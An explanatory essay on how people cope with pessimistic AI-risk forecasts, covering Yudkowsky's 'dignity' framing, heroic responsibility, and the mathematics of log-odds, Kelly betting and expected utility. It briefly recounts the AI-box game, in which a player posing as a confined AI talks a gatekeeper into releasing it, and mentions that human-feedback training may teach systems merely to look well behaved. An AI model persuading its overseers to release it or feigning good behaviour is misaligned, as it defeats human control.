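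A critic objected that people earn dignity by raising the odds, not by trying, and that anyone who believes a project has no chance, not even one in 10^20, should look for a better one. The writer agreed and explained that total futility was an extreme case. Someone who can stay calm and productive there can do so in any less dire situation, the writer argued, and calm is more useful than continual panic. In an April 2023 update, the writer reported that thoughts of doom hardly hurt anymore. This is one person's experience, and the writer admitted to explaining the method poorly. The method probably depended on meditation practice.

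### Expected value and what remains

The simplest alternative is to maximize expected utility (EU), the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This approach keeps survival as the goal and offers no consolation. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post based on a thought from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, working hard for an unlikely rescue still has enormous expected utility because the future at stake is so large.

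Suppose one person's career raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, this saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If survival would also let 10^16 people live in the future, the same career adds ten billion future lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. The post makes a similar comparison, in which a person in a gloomy world can no longer expect to save a cosmic civilization but may still save the equivalent of a planetary one.

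On this account, gloomy feelings are useful only when they concern something a person can change. Worrying about a fixed amount of doom is like worrying about sunk costs. Someone who receives bad news should let themselves feel it, then go back to choosing the best available action as usual.

This reasoning also answers the objection that playing to one's outs ignores the sacrifices involved. A sacrifice can be worth making for a 2% improvement but not for a 0.02% one, because their expected values differ. The reasoning is weaker on motivation, the problem Yudkowsky started from, because people told to carry on as normal may not know how. A reader of the post cited the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that optimism is a duty, on the grounds that only optimists work to improve the world. That isn't true of everyone, since an expected-value argument alone is enough to motivate some people,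 but it may be true of most.

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, a LessWrong member, tries to help readers cope psychologically with long odds. Ruby compares the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone is a patient, including Ruby. Ruby argues that what remains is still worth keeping, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last $1,000. Ruby counts present goods as part of what remains, including meals, music and time with an infant daughter.

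Ruby adds rules for handling painful feelings, drawing on acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy in which people learn to make room for unpleasant emotions. A person accepts the feeling but should keep trying to change the reality behind it. Ruby considers it legitimate to change a feeling by making one's beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, but not by adopting a false belief or by looking away from the danger in a way that makes one worse at dealing with it. By this test, Turner's detachment is acceptable as long as the cheerful person still looks at the danger as often as the work requires.

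Ruby also feels tempted to raise p(doom), a temptation that Yudkowsky's warnings mostly leave out. Many people would rather face a certain evil than an uncertain one, and bad news hurts less when they have no hope left. Pessimists may therefore find relief in certainty of doom, as others do in comfortable improbabilities. Ruby resists by keeping open a chance of perhaps 3% or 5% that things turn out well.

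Ruby agrees with Yudkowsky that people at the flat bottom of the success curve should sacrifice less of the present. He credits Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, with the idea of a trade between one's selves in different possible worlds. The selves whose efforts can make a difference work harder, and in return the others spend more time on their hobbies.

### Whether "dignity" means dignity

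People who work on AI risk now use "undignified" in conversation, and some have argued about what it means. One took it as playful shorthand for an unfortunate, avoidable error, and gave the example that it would be undignified if AI took over because nobody had really tried off-policy probes. These are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and are trained on text the model did not write.

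Another participant insisted that "dignity" keeps its ordinary meaning of being worthy of honor or respect. They cited a passage from *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* about the difference between being dragged into an arena to face a battle to the death and walking in with one's head held high. On this reading, Yudkowsky used the word in its usual sense to claim that a civilization facing extinction behaves honorably by improving its odds.

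A third person pointed to patients who, for the sake of dignity, ask doctors not to resuscitate them, which lowers their odds of survival. Someone who arranges to have their body frozen in the hope of later revival may be maximizing those odds, but few people would call this a dignified death in the usual sense. The defender of the ordinary meaning accepted that such choices can be dignified but replied that Yudkowsky was talking about civilizations.

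That reply settles what Yudkowsky meant, but the ordinary associations of "dignity" still cause confusion. In December 2022 Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis's essay *On Living in an Atomic Age* at a winter gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lewis hoped that the bomb, if it came, would find people working, bathing their children and playing tennis rather than huddled together like frightened sheep. Scammell and DivineMango present the reading as being about living and dying with dignity, and most people would agree. But by Yudkowsky's definition, playing tennis earns no dignity, because it does nothing to prevent a nuclear war.

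The gap matters to readers who use dignity to compare plans whose effect on survival they can't judge. They must be relying on an everyday sense of dignity, in which composure sometimes counts for more than effort. Readers of Ladish's post suggested replacing the slogan with "die with honor" or the Spartan phrase about returning with one's shield or on it. One objected that any phrase beginning with "dying with" suggests a person who is only going through the motions. The image of terminal illness need not imply surrender, since Ruby's analogy includes searching for an experimental treatment or even developing one. But most people who hear "death with dignity" will not add that part themselves.

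### What each approach involves

None of these approaches requires believing that survival is likely. They differ most in the feelings they recommend, and these lead to some differences in how people act, mainly in how readily they will stake everything on one plan.

| Approach | What to believe | What to feel | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity (Yudkowsky) | Survival is very unlikely, and any rescue will probably come as a surprise | Satisfaction in small gains, without counting on survival | Raise humanity's log-odds with work that needs no special luck |
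| Outs (Ladish) | Survival is unlikely, but a path to it may exist | Hope and engagement | Search for outs and work on what they would require |
| Refusal (AI_WAIFU) | Whatever the evidence supports | Defiance, and desire for a wonderful future | Plan carefully and aim for outright victory |
| Detached mood (Turner) | An honest assessment, however grim | Whatever makes one strongest and happiest | Whatever makes the most sense |
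| Peace with doom | Possibly that nothing will help | Calm, without craving or dread | Work on one's best guess anyway |
| Expected value | A small chance of saving an enormous future is worth a great deal | The blow of bad news, then no more worry about what is fixed | Choose the work with the highest expected value, counting its costs |

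## Heroic responsibility and its relation to dignity

AI_WAIFU's accusation that Yudkowsky had betrayed his own fictional hero concerned "heroic responsibility", an ethic Yudkowsky had popularized through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* defines it as "the responsibility to get the job done no matter what", and a person who accepts it can't shift any of it onto others. The page lists a summary of the dignity post as related reading, although the two ideas seem to conflict, because heroic responsibility requires success, while people can earn dignity by improving the odds even if everyone dies.

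### A conversation about bullies

In chapter 75 of the novel, Harry Potter and Hermione Granger disagree about how to protect a group of girls from bullies. Hermione thinks the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry answers that this is only what someone "playing the role of a responsible girl" would do. He says Hermione is still responsible for what happens if McGonagall fails to stop the bullies. In his view, she isn't excused by the school rules, by someone else being in charge, or by having tried her best, and her job isn't finished until the girls are permanently safe.

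Harry tells Hermione that whatever happens is "always your fault", which sounds likely to make her feel guilty. Yudkowsky endorsed the replies in a Reddit discussion of the chapter, and a podcaster quotes one of them in *(75) Production Notes*. Its writer offered a gentler reading, in which it doesn't matter whose fault an event is because responsibility refers to "what you are willing to do about it". In a later chapter, Harry tells McGonagall that there is no point in assigning fault to something you can't change. On this reading, Hermione should concentrate on her own next step because that is what she controls.

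A LessWrong commenter added that Harry's standard is for judging oneself. People use the ordinary kind of responsibility to judge and bargain with each other, and a school still has to decide which teacher deals with bullying.

Heroic responsibility also leaves room for delegation. One critic of the scene proposed that Harry instead tell McGonagall, watch what happens, and escalate if the bullying continues. The critic thought her involvement would help, since bullies busy hiding from McGonagall wouldn't know they also had to hide from Harry. Harry objects to telling McGonagall and then stopping, so he could accept this plan, in which someone checks the result and acts again if necessary.

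### Three essays from October 2008

One reader recalled that Yudkowsky vouches fully for only some statements in the novel, mainly those about science and rationality, so Harry's speech may not be exactly what Yudkowsky believes. But he had made a very similar demand in his own voice in three essays published within about a week in 2008.

In *Trying to Try* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes between aiming to flip a switch and aiming to try to flip it. Someone who aims to flip it looks for the plan most likely to work, while someone who aims to try is satisfied with almost any plan that might. Someone who only wants to try to make a million dollars can buy lunch, spend their last dollar on a lottery ticket and feel that they did their best with what was available. Yudkowsky concludes that people maximize their chances only when they want the result itself, without "consolation prizes just for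 trying".

A commenter who had failed as a historian and then succeeded as a mathematician disagreed. The commenter wrote that giving up sleep and everything else for history would have been dumb, and that a superficial attempt is right when something is hard and not very important. This is a good objection to the advice as a general rule, but it has less force when the goal is humanity's survival, which can't be swapped for another goal the way the commenter swapped history for mathematics.

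*Make an Extraordinary Effort* (Yudkowsky, 2008) separates a desperate effort from an extraordinary one. A desperate effort is straining to lift more weight than usual, which almost anyone can do for thirty seconds. No amount of straining will lift a truck, so that takes an extraordinary effort, which means using a method that nobody taught the person and that others may not understand. Yudkowsky ranked the extraordinary effort higher but considered it more dangerous, because a creative idea that goes wrong can injure bystanders, while straining may tear a muscle. He advised breaking rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason.

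The last essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), is about problems that seem to have no solution. Yudkowsky's example was a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. The other player could win by repeating "no". Yudkowsky won the first two games, the second for a stake of $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars, and he played three more, winning one and losing two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

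For such problems he recommended remembering every reason to expect failure while fully intending to succeed. Someone who forgets the reasons will seize on a false solution, and someone who intends only to make an effort will brainstorm a little, find nothing good and say "Oh well". He did not want people to raise their estimate of success even slightly. He also warned that they could lose, that losing would hurt, and that they should save this kind of effort for very special occasions. Fourteen years before he wrote about dignity, his heroic ideal already allowed for defeat and ruled out self-deception.

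### Jobs that belong to nobody

Heroic responsibility is most useful when nobody has taken charge of an important job. One LessWrong commenter imagined an intern in a company's legal department who sees the other departments passing an urgent problem around. The intern goes to each department head and presses them to decide who will handle it. If the heads won't take advice from an intern, the intern finds another way to persuade them, perhaps by letting them think the idea was their own.

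The commenter's real-life example was E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that the company was sending guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. It wasn't his job to wonder why, but he worked out that people in the Congo were losing their resources at gunpoint, and he made it his mission to expose and stop the abuses.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives reasons why institutions leave such problems alone. The people who make a decision may gain nothing by making it well, or they may have no reliable way to learn what others know. Sometimes everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no one can improve by acting alone. The race between AI companies, as Yudkowsky describes it, is an example of this.

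An outsider who wants to step in must then decide whether to trust their own judgment. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the book's main question to be when anyone can rationally act as though they know better than leading experts. Yudkowsky applied the question to himself in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue set in 2010, the year he began the novel. The title refers to the permission that people seem to think others need before attempting something important, which Morel did not have.

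Yudkowsky warns against abusing this argument in *Living in an inadequate world* (2017), a chapter of the same book. He says sloppy thinkers will find a broken institution every time they look for one. Because they reach the same verdict everywhere, they learn nothing about the particular institution they are judging. For instance, they might dismiss what physicists know about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken.

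A would-be hero also has to ask whether the job needs doing and whether anyone else will do it. Skyler Crossman's *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech for a gathering of LessWrong readers, disputes a line that many of them like to quote from a novel: "Somebody has to and no one else will". Crossman argues that nobody really has to fix a badly organized book review, and that other people often do step forward. Crossman mentions volunteers who let doctors infect them with dysentery for a medical trial, and thinks others would have taken their places if they had declined.

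Suppose nine other people could do a job, and each independently has a 30% chance of stepping in. At least one of them will do so about 96% of the time, so a tenth person usually isn't needed. If each has only a 2% chance, the job goes undone about 83% of the time. Heroic responsibility is good advice in the second situation, but in the first it mostly causes needless strain. The newcomers who had assumed that MIRI was handling alignment thought they were in the first situation when they were in the second.

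### What it does to people

If even trying your best is no excuse, it is hard to know when you have done enough. Crossman points out that about 1.8 people die every second, some from preventable causes, and observes that the community has a lot of burnout "for some reason". Crossman would rather people chose to help than felt they had to. Another LessWrong member, writing about the idea from the perspective of an anxiety disorder, complained that hearing "you are responsible for this" doesn't tell people they are allowed to delegate. The three-step plan for Hermione shows that they are, but an anxious reader of Harry's speech could easily miss this.

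The commenter who admired Morel also said that some rationalists get heroic responsibility wrong by trying to take it for everything, in an anxious and exhausting way, or by acting as if nobody else could take it. Other readers objected to relying on heroes at all. In a discussion of nursing, one argued that hospitals should build habits and teams so that a patient's health never depends on one person deciding to be heroic. This is surely right for hospitals, although somebody has to build them, and that may not be anyone's assigned job either.

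In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg (2015) objected on behalf of people who don't want to be heroes. She was a nurse, and had thought about leaving the rationality community because its members kept pressing her to become more ambitious. Then a friend suggested that she might be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose competence and loyalty are the reason Frodo succeeds. Other people recognized themselves in this too. Dixon-Luinenburg denied that such people merely lack confidence, and suspected that the community's focus on heroes was driving many of them away. Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed her view, and apologized for any part he had played in making people "focus too much on the hero thing".

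One commenter feared that self-described heroes would exploit their sidekicks. Sarah Constantin, whom Dixon-Luinenburg quotes, had pointed out that Samwise stands up to Frodo and makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is ruining it. A helper like this has a good deal of heroic responsibility, since he answers for the result without wanting to lead. He is also harder to exploit, because his first loyalty is to the mission.

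A LessWrong member argued in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) that Osama bin Laden took heroic responsibility just as Martin Luther King did, so people should check whether a goal is right before they cheer on someone who will do whatever it takes to reach it. In the discussion of *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a participant who often adopts the heroic mindset refused to encourage it in others because its record seemed "quite bad" and people predictably took on more than they could handle. Critics worry that heroic responsibility gives people an excuse to act alone and ignore boards, courts and other checks. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky has always told people to stay within ethical limits.

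### Resolve without guilt

Soares offered an answer to the problem of guilt years before the dignity post, in a long series of posts called *Replacing Guilt*. He argues that people can work hard for something because they care about it, without feeling obligated. Although 150,000 people die every day, he does not feel guilty for failing to work until he drops. He considers working that hard psychologically impossible, so he resolves to do everything he can within his limits.

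Soares also distinguishes despair from a sense that nothing matters. An empty universe would probably not make anyone despair, he argues, because it would contain nothing to lose. People despair over this one because it has friendships and discoveries and could be so much better. He suggests they treat despair as a reminder that something is worth saving.

He asks readers to accept that they may lose and to let go of dreams of total victory. This could become an excuse for a feeble attempt, but Soares guards against that in another post, *There is no try*, by recommending a few weeks without the word "try". The exercise is meant to help people notice whether they are taking concrete, useful steps or just waiting until enough time has passed to say "well I tried".

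This gives people a reasonable place to stop each day, which Harry's speech does not. Soares says that resolve is a more robust motive than guilt "for me, at least", and he offers no evidence about anyone else. His approach contradicts Harry if we take Harry literally, since Harry doesn't accept a person's limits as an excuse. But it fits the Reddit reading well, because someone can be willing to do all they can about a problem without blaming themselves for what they couldn't do.

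### What dignity keeps

Dignity looks like a dangerous goal by the standards of *Trying to Try*, where Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that it is far easier to convince yourself that you are maximizing your chance of success than that you will succeed. In 2022 he told people to aim at raising humanity's log-odds of survival, which is close to the goal he had warned about, and he added personal dignity points that look much like consolation prizes. He also gave the dignity he had already earned as a reason for taking time off, an excuse that Harry would not have accepted from Hermione.

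A reader of the dignity post suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, expecting this to motivate people better without making the post less accurate. The swap works for most of the practical advice, since a hero can also tell the truth, refuse to rely on comforting but unlikely assumptions, and prepare for an unexpected opportunity. It works badly for Yudkowsky's ranking of the ways everyone might die, because Harry would call all of them failures.

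Between 2008 and 2022, Yudkowsky's forecast changed much more than his rules for honest thinking. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he described a state of mind in which a person expects neither certain defeat nor certain victory. He declined to give a probability that humanity would survive, because he didn't know how to estimate it. He also thought a problem that looks impossible may look less so after a year or five years of study. MIRI studied alignment for much longer than that, and by 2022 he thought that almost certainly no one would solve it.

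In the older essay, Yudkowsky warned that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. He had also forbidden himself to pretend that the odds were better. Dignity gave him a standard that someone who expects to lose can still meet, or can fail to meet by being lazy or dishonest. Seen this way, dignity extends the heroic ideal to a case it didn't cover.

A commenter replying to AI_WAIFU told the story of a man who couldn't give up on his time machine. The commenter thought the man had overestimated how much of the outcome depended on him, and should have scaled down his ambitions as the evidence came in. Heroic responsibility makes this mistake easy to make, because people can easily hear "it's always your fault" as "you could always have prevented it". But accepting responsibility for an outcome doesn't give anyone more power over it.

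The story is an imperfect analogy for AI. Its hero could have given up on the time machine, invented flying cars and lived happily, but people who give up on survival have no comparable alternative. Physics may also rule out time travel, while nobody has shown that alignment or an international halt is impossible. For someone working on AI, scaling down therefore means choosing a smaller contribution to the same goal, such as making it more likely that somebody will produce a warning. A person can take full responsibility for that contribution while still expecting humanity to die.

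Dignity therefore keeps the duty to act but drops the rule that only success counts. This better suits people like Samwise, who can earn dignity by helping with someone else's project. But the old rule made people ask what would be enough. In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky quotes a fantasy novel in which one character tells another to ask "what needs to be done" instead of what he could do. A researcher who adds a hundredth of a bit each year may feel satisfied with her dignity. At that rate, she would need a thousand years to add the ten bits that separate a 0.1% chance of survival from a 50% chance. If she asks what would be enough, she will see that she needs a different method or a great many colleagues. She can still ask this under the dignity stance, but she can earn dignity points without asking it.

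MIRI's leaders later looked for a different method. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky had refused to make plans that depended on even 10% of people acting outside their comfort zone, and he preferred to think of a small, privately funded team building the AI. The international halt that MIRI now seeks would need many governments to cooperate. Yudkowsky gave up the method he had favored in 2008 but kept the goal, which is consistent with the advice in his essay.

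## How to count small gains in the chance of survival

A researcher can add up hundredths of a bit over a career only if the same piece of work is worth roughly the same number of bits wherever humanity stands on the logistic curve. Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue, offered this constant value as a rule of thumb, and a commenter on the dignity post described a model in which the value is exactly constant.

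### When work adds a constant number of bits

Suppose humanity survives if its alignment research is good enough. Let *m* be the quality people expect the research to reach, *T* the quality they think it needs, and *s* the spread of their uncertainty about the gap between the two. If that uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks like the normal bell curve with fatter tails, the chance of success is

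*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*)).

The odds are then e^((*m* − *T*)/*s*), and the log-odds in bits are about 1.44 × (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Work that raises *m* by one unit adds about 1.44/*s* bits. This figure doesn't depend on *T*, so people who disagree about how good the research must be can still agree on what the work contributed.

For example, if *s* is 1.44, each extra unit of quality adds one bit, which doubles the odds of survival. An optimist who expects the research to exceed the threshold by two units puts the odds at 4:1, or 80%. A pessimist who expects it to fall ten units short puts them at 1:1,024, or about 0.1%. One more unit of quality raises the optimist's estimate to 89% and the pessimist's to 0.2%.

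The two must share the same *s*, because someone with twice the uncertainty would credit the work with half as many bits. The result also depends on the logistic shape. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, moving from three units short to two raises the chance from 0.13% to 2.3%, a gain of 4.1 bits, while moving from one unit short to none gains only 2.4. Under a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme surprises far more likely, moving one unit closer gains about 0.015 bits from 100 units short and 1.6 from one unit short. Depending on the distribution, a pessimist could therefore credit the same work with more bits than an optimist does, or with almost none.

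Nobody knows which curve fits alignment research. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2021) points out that statisticians use the logistic curve mostly for mathematical convenience, which is no evidence that it is realistic. Howes wanted a scale of extinction risk on which each step toward safety would be worth the same spending, but wasn't sure one exists.

The value of reducing a risk depends on what comes afterward. Halving a one-time risk of 50% saves 25 percentage points, while halving a one-time risk of 1% saves only half a point. But if these are yearly risks that never go away, Howes calculates, halving the 50% risk extends humanity's expected future from two years to four, and halving the 1% risk extends it from 100 years to 200. Yudkowsky treats AI as a single test, so the first calculation applies to his view. Anyone who expects equally severe dangers after AI should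 value passing that test less.

### Agreeing about progress while disagreeing about doom

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording. He still liked the idea of valuing actions by their effect on the log-odds of survival, mainly because it helps people with very different forecasts talk to each other.

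Christiano imagined that researchers had a major success with a problem both he and Yudkowsky considered important, such as making sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model. Christiano's estimate of the risk might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. That cuts the risk by half in Christiano's estimate and by about a hundredth in Yudkowsky's, but the two changes are almost equal when measured in bits. Christiano's odds of survival go from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's go from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of 1.01 bits.

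Christiano concluded that two disagreements had been conflated, one about how much a result helps and one about how doomed humanity is anyway. He thought bits mostly captured the first, and that the real dispute was about the second. He also thought bits gave people better intuitions about the size of an effect.

Another commenter explained the idea with a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, because it rules out nine possibilities in ten. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes that 6.64 bits remain, and someone who thinks it has ten believes that almost 30 do, but they can agree on how much they have gained. In the same way, the commenter suggested, optimists and pessimists might agree that training AI from human feedback is a useful part of the solution, even if the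 pessimists expect everyone to die because other parts are missing.

The lock's bits measure the logarithm of the probability that a random guess will open it, while dignity measures the logarithm of the odds of survival. The two measures are nearly the same when the probability is small, but they diverge as it approaches 100%. Suppose two people have each learned two digits and now learn a third. For the person who thinks the lock has ten dials, this adds another 3.32 bits by either measure. For the person who thinks it has three, the chance of opening the lock goes from 10% to 100%, and the gain in log-odds is infinite.

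This weakens Christiano's point if survival requires several things to all go right. If researchers completely solve a problem they previously had a 50% chance of solving, someone who gives everything else a 0.1% chance of working out sees humanity's chance of survival double from 0.05% to 0.1%, a gain of one bit. Someone who gives everything else a 98% chance sees it rise from 49% to 98%, a gain of 5.7 bits. Christiano's two figures agree so closely because he chose them to agree, although the threshold model would also produce agreement.

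A third illustration used no logarithms. Survivors of a plane crash in the ocean know that the shore lies to the west. An optimist among them thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west.

People working on AI often disagree about whether a given piece of work raises or lowers the chance of survival. A pessimist may think that training from human feedback lowers it, because the technique teaches a system to look well behaved and makes its makers careless. No choice of unit will settle that disagreement. One participant asked Christiano whether measuring in bits had ever helped in a real conversation, and said they had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the mathematics to matter. The replies explained the idea well but gave no example of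 a conversation where it had helped.

People who agree on how many bits a discovery is worth can still reasonably disagree about what to do next. Christiano's imagined discovery would add ten percentage points to the chance of survival by his estimate and one by Yudkowsky's. If finishing it meant giving up something else of value, Christiano would have ten times as much reason as Yudkowsky to tell its inventors to go ahead.

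### What happens when people average log-odds

Suppose one plan would give humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. Under a second plan, a coin flip decides whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. The second plan's overall chance before the flip is 0.55%, so anyone who just wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But someone who averages the log-odds of the two outcomes will prefer the first plan. The log-odds are −9.96 bits at 0.1% and −6.63 bits at 1%, and their average of −8.30 is lower than the −7.64 bits at 0.5%. This method treats the second plan as equivalent to a fixed 0.32% chance of survival.

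The commenter who gave this example called the goal incoherent because it conflicts with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. If survival is all that matters, we can give it a utility of 1 and extinction a utility of 0. Expected utility is then the probability of survival, so the second plan is better.

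Averaging log-odds can also make information look harmful. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.55%, and a sealed report will reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, which are equally likely. The log-odds are −7.50 before anyone opens the report and will average −8.30 afterward. Opening it seems to lower the log-odds by 0.8 bits, even though it changes only what the reader believes. Someone trying to maximize the average would therefore leave the report sealed, contrary to the "death with dignity" advice to face the facts.

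The comment attributes this to the logarithm being convex, but the logarithm is concave, which means that the average of two numbers' logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average. Log-odds are concave only below a probability of 50%, where ranking plans by their average log-odds leads to too much caution. Above 50% they are convex, and the same ranking leads to too much risk-taking. For example, a coin flip between a 90% and a 99.9% chance of survival gives humanity a 94.95% chance overall, but its average log-odds equal those of a sure 99% chance. A person who ranked plans this way would choose the flip over a sure 97% chance, accepting two extra percentage points of extinction risk.

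A larger gamble shows the ambiguity in the post's definition. If humanity starts with a 1% chance of survival, and an action has a 20% chance of raising it to 10% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.1%, the expected probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 2.08%. The gamble therefore more than doubles the chance of survival. The average log-odds fall from −6.63 to −8.61, a loss of about two bits. But if we average the probabilities first and then take the log-odds of 2.08%, the gamble gains 1.07 bits.

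The post defines dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, which most naturally means the log-odds of the overall probability, with every uncertainty included. On that reading, the gamble earns dignity and the commenter's objection no longer applies, because maximizing the log-odds of the overall probability is the same as maximizing the probability. The objection applies only to people who score each possible result separately and then average the scores, which is easy to do if they think of bits as points to collect.

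For small steps the choice hardly matters, because a logarithm is nearly a straight line over short distances. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote a series on what he calls geometric rationality, makes this point in *Local memes against geometric rationality*. He gives the example of a donor to a movement that already has plenty of money. Even if the movement should be cautious with its total wealth, a single donor barely changes that total, and so should maximize the expected size of the donation. Garrabrant adds that this fails if many donors make the same decision for the same reasons, since they can then all gain or lose together. The same would be true if a hundred people each took a small gamble with humanity's chances because of the same theory.

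### Betting part of the bankroll

Yudkowsky answered the coherence objection by comparing humanity's odds to a gambler's money. If she stakes everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all, her expected wealth rises by 2%. But if she does this ten times in a row, she has only a 0.12% chance of not going broke. She would do better to use Kelly betting, which here means staking about 2% of her money each time to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth.

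He thought log-odds were a good short-term target for similar reasons, under three conditions. People must expect to get more chances to multiply the odds later, and must not expect chances to add a fixed amount of probability. The series of opportunities must also last long enough to reach diminishing returns, which for the gambler means having so much money that more is hardly useful.

To test this, suppose people decide now whether to take the gamble that starts from 1%, and later work then doubles the odds several times whatever the result.

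| Later doublings of the odds | Survival without the gamble | Survival with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 72.1% | 35.6% |

When few doublings are still to come, the gamble is right even though it lowers the average log-odds. With six or more to come, it is better to follow the average log-odds and refuse the gamble. A win adds about 3.5 bits, but those bits barely raise the chance of survival if later work would have made survival likely anyway. A loss removes 3.3 bits, so the same work would no longer be enough to make survival likely.

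Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his third condition, and his own forecast doesn't meet it. In the post he expected a handful of projects to contribute a few more bits in total before everyone died. If humanity starts at 0.1% and gains three bits, it ends at about 0.8%, still in the flat part of the curve. The comparison with a bankroll gives no reason for caution in that future, though it does if he is too pessimistic and much more good work is coming.

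Garrabrant saw the same weakness in the usual argument for Kelly betting. People who think the world is about to end have few rounds left, so they have less reason to care about long-run results. He still recommended caution, partly because people have practiced it all their lives and the last round is a bad time to change strategy.

The commenter who had raised the coherence objection argued instead that someone who really expected to gain log-odds in bet after bet should already have a high estimate of success, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold tomorrow. In the table, a person certain of eight later doublings should put humanity's present chance at 72%, not 1%, and the gamble would lower it to 36%. She can reject the gamble by comparing those two numbers, without using logarithms.

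The same rule implies that pessimists should expect their log-odds to fall on average as news comes in, as long as their estimates stay below 50%, because log-odds are a concave function of probability in that range. Most of the news will be slightly bad, but occasionally it will be very good.

Dignity can still be measured despite this problem, because the post counts what a person adds compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% with a researcher's work and 0.05% without it. She has contributed one bit, even if the forecast never changes because everyone expected her to do the work. The commenter allowed for a reply like this, suggesting that a more causal model of the situation might avoid the problem.

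The commenter also came to see log-odds as a useful search method, and compared them to WalkSAT, an algorithm for finding a solution that satisfies a long list of constraints. WalkSAT changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints. This gives it a direction to move in, even though a solution that breaks one constraint is as useless as one that breaks fifty. Programmers who train AI to play games similarly reward it for clearing levels or finding keys, although the aim is to beat the whole game.

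Search methods like these can get stuck. A system that earns points for collecting keys may keep collecting keys, and a WalkSAT search has to make some random moves to escape solutions that no single change can improve. People who collect bits could also get stuck if the only plans that could save humanity require giving up some of the bits they have.

Yudkowsky accepted this account of what the measure is for. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities", he wrote, while in the short term people chase log-odds until they are out of the "basement" of the curve. He thought the measure helped emotionally by turning good long-term play into something a person can enjoy pursuing today, provided the translation is correct. Another reader found this explanation so helpful that they wanted him to add it to the post. Without it, readers had to guess whether bits were the goal or only a way of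 keeping score, and the two interpretations would lead to different choices about gambles.

### Rejecting the theorem instead

Garrabrant offers a more radical defense of multiplying where others add. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, he rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when the same chance of some third option is mixed into both.

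His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already gets his way in most of the possible outcomes. This breaks the axiom, since the chance of California has reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston.

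Critics of such preferences usually warn that a trader could exploit them. Once the job falls through, the trader might offer to move the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse, because they chose their policy as a fair compromise across all the outcomes and stick to it whichever occurs.

The defense is plausible for Alice and Bob, but it doesn't support averaging log-odds of survival. In Garrabrant's definition, people calculate an option's expected value separately for each set of wishes and then combine these values by multiplying. If Alice and Bob both wanted only humanity's survival, they would share one set of wishes and have nothing to combine, so they would rank plans by the probability of survival.

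Elsewhere Garrabrant extends the idea from competing wishes to competing beliefs, so that each of a person's theories about the world influences what they do. That might justify some caution in a researcher undecided between two views of AI. He admits he lacks the mathematics for a complete theory. One critic objected that his methods are compromises for governing groups and already have names, such as Nash bargaining, and that calling them a rival form of rationality confuses people.

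### Allowing for the chance that the pessimists are wrong

The gain in the chance of survival from one bit also depends on the starting chance, which matters a great deal to anyone unsure of their pessimism. At a 0.1% chance of survival, one bit adds 0.1 percentage points. At 40%, one bit takes the odds from 2:3 to 4:3 and the chance to 57%, a gain of 17 points. Work that added only 0.006 bits at 40% would raise humanity's chances as much as a whole bit at 0.1%.

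Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a grim model in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% confident in a hopeful model in which the chance is 40%. Her overall estimate is 4.1%. If her work adds one bit under either model, her estimate rises to 5.9%, and about 95% of that increase comes from the model she thinks is probably wrong. The hopeful model would still account for more than half the increase if she were only 1% confident in it.

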